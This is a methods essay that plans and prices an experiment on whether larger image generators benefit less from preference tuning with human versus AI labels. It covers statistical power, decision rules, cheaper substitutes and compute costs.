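Every generator should use the same number of sampling steps and resolution, but not the same guidance. Chickering and colleagues found that the best guidance setting falls as generators get larger and train for longer, so a single setting would put some sizes at a disadvantage. The researchers should find the best setting for each base model and use it for both that model and its tuned version in every comparison.

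The mix of test prompts can decide the result. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, a fifth of the prompts asked for objects in a particular position. On these, people judged the tuned generator's images correct 37 percentage points more often than the base model's best-of-16 images. On the rest, the two methods were about equal. A test with twice as many position prompts would have shown a much larger advantage for tuning. The plan should fix the mix in advance, preferably to match what users ask for. It should also include enough hard prompts that the largest generator still has room to improve.

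The final judges must be people who gave no training labels. A generator tuned on someone's votes may learn that person's taste, and their vote in the final test would favour human labels over AI labels. But the judges shouldn't come from a different population either, because a difference in taste would count against the human labels. The simplest solution is to recruit one large group and randomly assign each person either to label training pairs or to judge the results. The judges shouldn't know which image came from the tuned generator.

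### Reading the regression

The analysis fits one equation to the results from own pairs:

preference gain = a + b × log₂(size) + c × S + d × S × log₂(size) + e × log₂(labels)

Size is in billions of parameters, and S is ½ for human labels and −½ for AI labels. With this coding, b is the change in preference gain each time size doubles, averaged over the two label sources. A negative b means diminishing returns in size. The coefficient d is the change per doubling with human labels minus the change with AI labels, so d = 0 means that size has the same effect with both. Some invented win rates at the smallest and largest sizes show how to read the two together:

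| Human labels, 1 to 8 billion | AI labels, 1 to 8 billion | b | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to 65% | 70% to 65% | −0.076 | 0 |
| 70% to 65% | 70% to 70% | −0.038 | −0.076 |
| 70% to 65% | 70% to 60% | −0.112 | 0.071 |

In the middle row, b is negative even though returns don't diminish with AI labels. Whenever d clearly differs from zero, the researchers should therefore report separate slopes for human labels (b + d/2) and AI labels (b − d/2).

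The coefficient e is the gain from doubling the number of labels. The researchers can't use this equation to test whether labels have diminishing returns, because taking the logarithm already assumes that they do. Under the equation, going from 20,000 to 30,000 labels must add less than going from 10,000 to 20,000. To test that assumption, the researchers would have to compare this fit with one that uses the number of labels instead of its logarithm.

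The equation also assumes that extra labels help equally at every model size and from both sources, which may be wrong. *SAIL*'s results suggest that SDXL needed fewer labels than Stable Diffusion 1.5 to get most of its gain. In *DeDPO* (2026), adding more AI-labelled pairs to a small set of good labels hardly helped ordinary DPO. PickScore stayed between 21.69 and 21.82, and the scores got worse with the largest number of pairs. The plan should therefore include a second fit with two more products, log label count times model size and log label count times label source.

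### How many prompts and runs

Suppose the smallest generator wins 70% of comparisons with its base model and the largest wins 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent prompts needed for each generator is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370

Using the same prompts for both generators could reduce this a little. If the two generators' results on a prompt have a correlation of 0.2, about 1,100 prompts are enough. Asking three people about each prompt reduces the number of prompts needed, but not the number of votes. If the correlation between the three people's votes is 0.3, the test needs about 730 prompts but 2,200 votes per generator.

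*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* shows how a comparison with too few prompts can miss a gap. In its originally planned human comparison, on 80 prompts, the best of 16 base images was 1.3 points behind one tuned image, with a 95% interval from 8.8 behind to 6.3 ahead. Two later checks, each with 398 prompts, found gaps of 5.5 and 6.5 points, and neither interval included zero.

Detecting a difference between human and AI labels takes more votes. Suppose the win rate falls from 70% to 65% with human labels but stays at 70% with AI labels. The estimate combines four uncertain win rates instead of two, so each needs about 2,700 prompts, twice as many as before. The total number of votes is therefore about four times as large.

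More prompts can't remove the variation between runs. Suppose repeats of the same run have a standard deviation of 0.10 in preference gain. With nine runs for each combination of size and label source, the chance of detecting this difference between label sources falls from about 80% to below 60%, even with 2,700 prompts. A pilot should measure this variation before the researchers choose the number of repeats.

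Repeated tuning runs also can't show how much two base models of the same size would differ. If one of the four responds unusually well to tuning, all of its runs will share that advantage. Suppose the standard deviation between base models of the same size is 0.05. With four models, the uncertainty in b would then be about ±0.096, even with unlimited votes and tuning runs. That is larger than the effect of a fall from 70% to 65%, which corresponds to b = −0.076. Pretraining the two smallest generators a second time and including the new versions in the whole experiment would reduce the uncertainty to about ±0.053. This is probably a better use of money than more votes, and a good reason to treat four generators as a minimum.

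This problem affects the comparison of label sources less, because tuning on either set of labels starts from the same base model. If a base model responds unusually well to all tuning, that affects both gains equally and cancels out of d.

### Yes, no or undecided

A nonsignificant result isn't evidence that size has no effect, since a small experiment would often produce one even if size mattered. The plan therefore has to include the smallest effect that would matter. A reasonable choice is a fall from 70% to 65% between 1 and 8 billion parameters, which is a change of −0.076 in log-odds per doubling.

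Whether larger generators gain less depends on the 95% interval for b, which must allow for differences between base models. If the whole interval is below zero (for example, −0.12 to −0.02), the answer is yes. If its upper end is zero or higher and its lower end is above −0.076 (for example, −0.05 to 0.03), the answer is no, because the experiment has ruled out a fall large enough to matter. If the interval includes both zero and −0.076 (for example, −0.10 to 0.02), the question is undecided.

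An interval for d that excludes zero means that the effect of size differs between human and AI labels. If the interval includes zero and lies between −0.076 and 0.076, any difference is too small to matter. If it includes zero but extends beyond either limit, the result is inconclusive. Even if there is no difference, 2,700 prompts would give only about a 60% chance of showing that any difference is too small to matter. Raising this chance to 80% takes about 3,600 prompts, or 400 for each of the nine runs, if variation between runs is negligible. At 400 prompts per run, all 96 runs would need 38,400 final votes.

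If the secondary comparison between each run's best version gives the opposite answer, the result should count as undecided. Otherwise, the researchers could choose the comparison they liked better after seeing both.

With these rules, forecasters could predict the outcome before anyone runs the experiment. For example, they could estimate the probability that, by the end of 2029, a published experiment with at least four generators of one family, an eightfold range of sizes and independent human judges will yield an interval for b wholly below zero. This question should be void if no experiment qualifies, and forecasters should estimate separately how likely a qualifying experiment is. If the two questions were combined, a low probability of "yes" might mean only that forecasters expect nobody to pay for the experiment.

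### Cheaper substitutes

Tuning small generators and extrapolating to larger ones would save money. Khatri and colleagues accurately predicted the second half of long reinforcement learning runs from the first half. But they extrapolated the compute spent on one language model, and left a law that covers model size to future work. They also found that some methods that look better with little compute fall behind with more, so the best tuning method for small generators might not be the best for large ones.

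Small errors grow quickly when researchers extrapolate across sizes. Suppose they tune generators of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 billion parameters, and the measured gains scatter around a straight line with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the line predicts a gain of 0.85 at 32 billion parameters, the 95% interval runs from about 0.31 to 1.39, which corresponds to win rates of 58% to 80%. This interval also assumes the line stays straight. If gains start to shrink only above 8 billion parameters, researchers can't detect it by testing only these small generators. Predictions for 32 billion parameters based on the full experiment have the same problem, though less severely.

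A second substitute requires no tuning. For each base model, a judge picks the best of N images, and people compare it with a random image from the same model. This shows how much a generator could improve by producing its best images more often. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* uses a related measure, the number of base images a perfect judge must choose from to match one tuned image. That number was 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 6.4 for the much larger FLUX.1-dev, with overlapping intervals. By this measure, tuning helped the larger generator about as much as the smaller one, but both were tuned for correctness, not preference, and they come from different families.

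Best-of-N sampling misses whatever tuning adds beyond the base model's own good images. On the same study's position prompts, people found a correct image among eight from the base model only 52% of the time, while a single tuned image was correct 92% of the time. Best-of-N sampling could also show diminishing returns where tuning has none. If a larger generator's images are more alike, picking the best one helps less, but tuning could still improve them all.

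The relationship between the two methods also varies by task. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* reports that tuning for correct objects and positions raised the average single-image score on a difficult test from 0.18 to 0.24. When a judge picked the best of 128 images, the base model scored 0.69 and the tuned model 0.67. For preference, however, the tuned model's lead stayed about the same as the number of images grew. Best-of-N results from one kind of task could therefore give the wrong idea about another.

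A third option is to save one generator at several points in its pretraining and tune each version. Shen and colleagues did this with a 1-billion-parameter language model and got 14 starting points from one pretraining run. They finished each version with a short period of training at a falling learning rate, so that the earlier ones weren't just half-finished. Doing the same with an image generator would directly test whether better base models gain less from preference labels, without the need to pretrain a family of models.

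Comparing successive versions of one generator wouldn't test whether generators with more parameters learn more from each label, because the number of parameters never changes. Suppose better pretraining reduces the gain by 0.2 and extra parameters raise it by 0.2. Later versions of one generator would then gain less than earlier ones, but a larger, better-pretrained generator would gain as much as a small one. The versions also share an architecture and early training, so 14 versions provide much less independent evidence than 14 separately trained generators.

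## Why the experiment is expensive

At plausible prices, the four-generator experiment would cost a little over $300,000 before salaries, with about four fifths of that spent on pretraining the base models. Tuning with DPO on a fixed set of pairs is cheap, but tuning costs at least twenty times as much if the generators have to keep making new images.

### The cost of one image

A neural network performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per parameter for every image token it processes. A generator with N parameters and T tokens per image therefore needs about 2NT operations for each denoising step. Guidance doubles this, because the generator has to predict once with the prompt and once without it. For S steps, the total is:

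operations per image = 4 × N × T × S

An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels typically has 4,096 tokens. Generating one in 40 steps with a 20-billion-parameter model takes 1.3 × 10^16 operations. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100, does this in 33 seconds. A million images take about 9,100 GPU hours, or a tenth of that with a 2-billion-parameter model. A million is realistic for reinforcement learning, since *Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* describes tuning over millions of images.

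The formula leaves out attention, the part of the network that compares every token with every other. In a standard transformer of width d, attention adds about T/(6d) of the compute the formula gives. That is 44% at the width of the 2-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 3 model and 28% at the width of the 8-billion-parameter one, so the larger model takes somewhat less than four times as much compute to run.

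Gradient steps can take more compute than sampling. Training on one denoising step takes about 6NT operations, so training on all 40 steps of a million images would add 13,700 GPU hours for the 20-billion-parameter generator. Developers can reduce this by training on only some of the steps.

The reward model's share of the compute depends on the generator. A reward model with 27 billion parameters that processes 1,500 tokens of image and text needs about 8 × 10^13 operations, less than 1% of what the large generator uses for the image. But a generator with 1 billion parameters that makes a 1,024-token image in ten steps without guidance needs a quarter as many operations as that reward model. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) recommends reporting the compute for sampling, updates and the reward model separately. In its experiments with language models, the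 best division of compute among the three varied with model size and the kind of reward.

### The bill for the whole design

Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to compute the changes to the weights. The four base models have 15 billion parameters in total, and each must train on the same 1.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 1.4 × 10^23 operations, or 100,000 GPU hours, more than half of it for the largest model.

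DPO takes much less compute. For each pair, the generator trains on both images and its frozen copy makes a prediction for each, which takes 16NT operations. If each image has 1,024 tokens and each run processes 400,000 pairs (ten passes through the largest set of labels), a run takes about 36 GPU hours for the largest generator and 5 for the smallest.

The table assumes that a GPU hour costs $2.50, a human vote 10 cents (15 seconds of work at $24 an hour, including fees) and an AI label 1 cent. It also assumes that the trial runs are a quarter as long as the others. The last column includes second versions of the two smallest base models.

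| Part | Amount, four base models | Cost, four base models | Cost, six base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100,000 GPU hours | $250,000 | $300,000 |
| Images for labelling and testing | 440 GPU hours | $1,100 | $1,300 |
| Tuning, including trial runs | 2,050 GPU hours | $5,100 | $6,100 |
| Human training labels | 480,000 | $48,000 | $72,000 |
| AI training labels | 480,000 | $4,800 | $7,200 |
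| Final human votes | 38,400 | $3,800 | $5,800 |
| Total | | $313,000 | $392,000 |

These estimates are low because they leave out failed pretraining runs, hardware that runs below the assumed speed, and the votes needed to choose training settings.

Repeating every tuning run once more would take under 600 GPU hours, or about $1,400, but new human labels for the repeat would cost $16,000. Training a base model again is probably more useful, but it would cost $17,000 for the smallest model and $133,000 for the largest, before any labels. Researchers can also spend money on making runs steadier instead of adding more. In *Efficient 3D Content Reconstruction and Generation*, larger batches made reward curves more stable but increased computation proportionally.

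Pretraining cost rises faster than generator size, because a larger generator needs more training images and more computation per image. If the four sizes ranged from 2.5 to 20 billion parameters instead of 1 to 8 billion, pretraining would cost 6.25 times as much, or about $1.6 million.

Replacing DPO with reinforcement learning would also change the balance of costs. If each of the 96 main runs sampled a million images, sampling alone would take 41,000 GPU hours and cost about $100,000.

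### What researchers have spent

Published running times suggest that real tuning runs can be much more expensive than this arithmetic implies. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) compares the total hours that three methods needed on Nvidia's A100, an older and slower GPU than the H100. SPO (step-by-step preference optimization) collects preferences at individual denoising steps. The paper's own method, LPO (latent preference optimization), does the same without turning the compressed images into pixels.

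| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 240 | 2,560 |
| SPO, including its reward model | 80 | 234 |
| LPO, including its reward model | 23 | 92 |

Diffusion-DPO cost about 11 times as much for SDXL as for the smaller model. This is close to the formula's prediction, because SDXL has nearly three times as many parameters and normally makes images with four times as many pixels. The other two methods cost only three to four times as much for SDXL, so the cost of tuning a generator depends on more than its size.

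If each of the 96 runs took as many GPU hours as Diffusion-DPO on SDXL, tuning would take 246,000 A100 hours. It should take much less, because the proposed design uses smaller images and its largest label set has about 1/21 as many pairs as Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used for Diffusion-DPO. Still, a pilot run would give a better budget estimate than the formula.

A university group could run small experiments. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) reports between 83 and 220 hours on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, for tuning runs that raised an automatic aesthetic score. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, report more than a million H100 hours and ten thousand human votes across their experiments with images and high-resolution video. They don't give separate GPU hours for images and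 video, and video takes much more compute, so the total is a poor guide to what one image run needs. But the proposed experiment would take about a tenth of that total, which a large company could easily afford.

### Labels that have to be bought again

The design uses a separate set of 120,000 human labels for each generator, because labels on one generator's images may not help another improve. Each set costs $12,000, so the total cost rises with the number of generators, whereas a single shared set would cost $12,000 in total.

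AI labels can't carry over between generators either, but replacing them takes less time and labour. Wu and colleagues, who built the VisionPrefer collection with GPT-4V, compare speed and labour rather than dollar costs. They note that Pick-a-Pic relied on about 6,394 web users and HPD v2 on 57 trained annotators. One GPT-4V request rated four images on one quality, which yields six pairwise comparisons. Each of their two API connections could handle about 10,000 requests a day, so the two together produced about 120,000 comparisons a day.

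Wu and colleagues say the whole collection took about 15 days, but rating 179,000 prompts separately on four qualities would take about 36 days at that speed, so at least one of the figures must be approximate. The six comparisons from one request aren't independent, because if GPT-4V rates one image too highly, all three comparisons that involve it can be wrong.

The proposed experiment has only two images per prompt, so each request would yield one comparison. Under the same request limits, collecting 480,000 AI labels would take 24 days, while fifty people working full time could finish in about a week at 15 seconds per vote. Current services may allow far more requests, but the main advantage of AI labels is probably price rather than speed.

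AI labels can save money even if they are noisier than human labels. At the assumed prices, an AI label costs a tenth as much as a human one. If it provides half as much information, as the rough estimate for GPT-4V on HPD suggests, the same amount of information costs a fifth as much. This saving disappears if the AI judge is consistently biased.

The final votes are a small part of the cost, but researchers can easily waste them. In *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), a study of video generators, 16 annotators each judged videos from 200 prompts with three random seeds per prompt, giving 9,600 judgments. They preferred the tuned generator in 29% of cases and the base model in 17%, and called the rest ties. The 95% interval for the 12-point difference ran from 5 to 19, a margin of 7 points either way. With independent judgments, the margin would have been about 1.3 points, so the 9,600 judgments were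 about as informative as 350 independent ones. The proposed design avoids most of this waste by asking only one person about each prompt.

Researchers can't replace these votes with the reward or the KL distance, because neither reliably shows when images have deteriorated. Ye and colleagues found that two existing methods raised a video generator's reward, but people preferred the original videos. In another run, the KL distance stayed stable while noisy textures appeared in the videos.

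### Savings that could favour one size

Most published methods for saving money reduce the cost of tuning, which is less than 2% of the total cost with DPO. They matter much more for reinforcement learning, but several of them could create or hide a difference between model sizes.

LoRA, which trains small corrections to frozen weights, mainly saves memory. The developer doesn't have to store gradients for the frozen weights, and the frozen copy that DPO needs is the same network with the corrections switched off. LoRA saves only a modest amount of computation, because each update still requires forward and backward passes through the whole network. Wilhelm and Kao assume that even a very small correction leaves about 85% of the computation in an update.

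*Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (2026) applied LoRA with a rank of 32 to Z-Image, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and the much larger Qwen-Image. Using the same rank is sensible for testing a method on several generators, but in a comparison of sizes it means training a smaller fraction of the larger generator's weights. The paper also used images of 512 by 512 pixels, which have a quarter as many tokens as images of 1024 by 1024. If a larger generator improves mostly in fine detail, voters might not see the improvement at the lower resolution.

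Reusing one model's training settings for another would also save money, but it may make training unstable. In *DiffusionART*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tuned the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1-dev with DiffusionNFT, using settings from the smaller Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The reward fluctuated sharply, and FLUX.1-dev ended with a GenEval score of 0.85, compared with 0.97 for their own method. They attribute the instability to the lack of retuning, but someone who saw only the DiffusionNFT runs could mistake it for a weakness of large generators. The 96 trial runs in the proposed design would cost about $1,000 in computing time, so there is little reason to skip them.

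Wan and colleagues also saved a lot of compute by generating fewer samples per prompt. On a video generator with 13 billion parameters, 400 training steps took 883 GPU hours with eight videos per prompt and 261 with two. The final reward was about the same, at 12.1 and 12.2. But it was only 10.9 with four videos, so the results probably vary by chance from run to run. Two samples may also be too few for a large image generator if its images for a prompt are closer in quality, because a pair would often have no clear winner.

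Another approach generates many samples but uses little compute on most of them. In *FP4 Explore, BF16 Train*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) first generate 96 rough images per prompt in six steps, using 4-bit numbers. They keep the starting noise of the best 12 and the worst 12, then make those 24 images again in ten steps with 16-bit numbers. If a 4-bit step takes a quarter of the compute of a 16-bit step, the total is equivalent to 96 × 6/4 + 24 × 10 = 384 steps at 16 bits. Making all 96 images in ten 16-bit steps each would take 960 steps, or 2.5 times as many, which is close to the 2.4-fold speedup that Li and colleagues report for this comparison.

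Training directly on the 4-bit images made the results worse and training less stable, so the chosen images are generated again at higher precision. The 4-bit images only need to be good enough to rank the candidates correctly. That could be harder with a larger generator if its candidates have closer true scores. If low precision shifts each image's score by a random amount, the ranking will suffer more when the true scores are close. Researchers could check this by comparing the 4-bit and final rankings at each generator size, which requires no human votes.

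The LPO reward model takes little compute because it scores the compressed, noisy image directly. It normally starts as a copy of the generator it will score, so a larger generator would get a larger reward model, and the experiment could not separate the effects of the two sizes. Using a single reward model for the whole family would avoid this. The LPO paper shows that this can work when two generators use the same image encoder. A reward model built from Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 48.6 to 56.0. The same reward model lowered the score of SDXL, which has a different encoder, from 49.4 to 40.9. But a reward model built from the smallest generator might not detect the errors that the largest one still makes, and the paper tested only older network designs.

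A method that saves compute at one scale can require extra compute at another. *FewStepRL* (2026) found that methods that follow the reward model's gradient used less compute than the alternatives for images but the most for video. This is probably because videos have many more tokens and use larger decoders and reward models.

Finally, researchers could limit the cost by giving models of every size the same computing budget. Wilhelm and Kao did this with language models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters by reducing the number of updates in proportion to size, so the largest got about a fifth as many as the smallest. This comparison helps a developer with a fixed budget decide which model to tune. But it doesn't isolate how much each size gains from the same labels, because the largest generator could gain less simply from having its training stopped sooner.

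### Who can tune the largest generators

Only OpenAI can tune GPT Image 2.5 and only Google can tune Nano Banana 2, because outsiders can buy images from these services but can't access the weights. Outsiders also don't know how many parameters the models have, so they can't estimate the cost of the experiment.

Outside researchers can tune large open generators such as Qwen-Image and FLUX.2-dev, but these don't come in several sizes with the same pretraining. Stable Diffusion 3.5 is closer to what the experiment needs because its Medium and Large versions both have open weights. Using them would remove the cost of pretraining and bring the total below $50,000 at the prices assumed above. However, there are only two sizes, they differ in design, and both may already have been tuned on preference labels.

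A company that already has a family of base models would save the same $250,000 and could include larger models. Independent researchers could choose the prompts and labels, while the company runs the tuning and gives them only the images. This would keep the company's weights secret, but readers would have to trust that it trained every size as agreed and reported every run.
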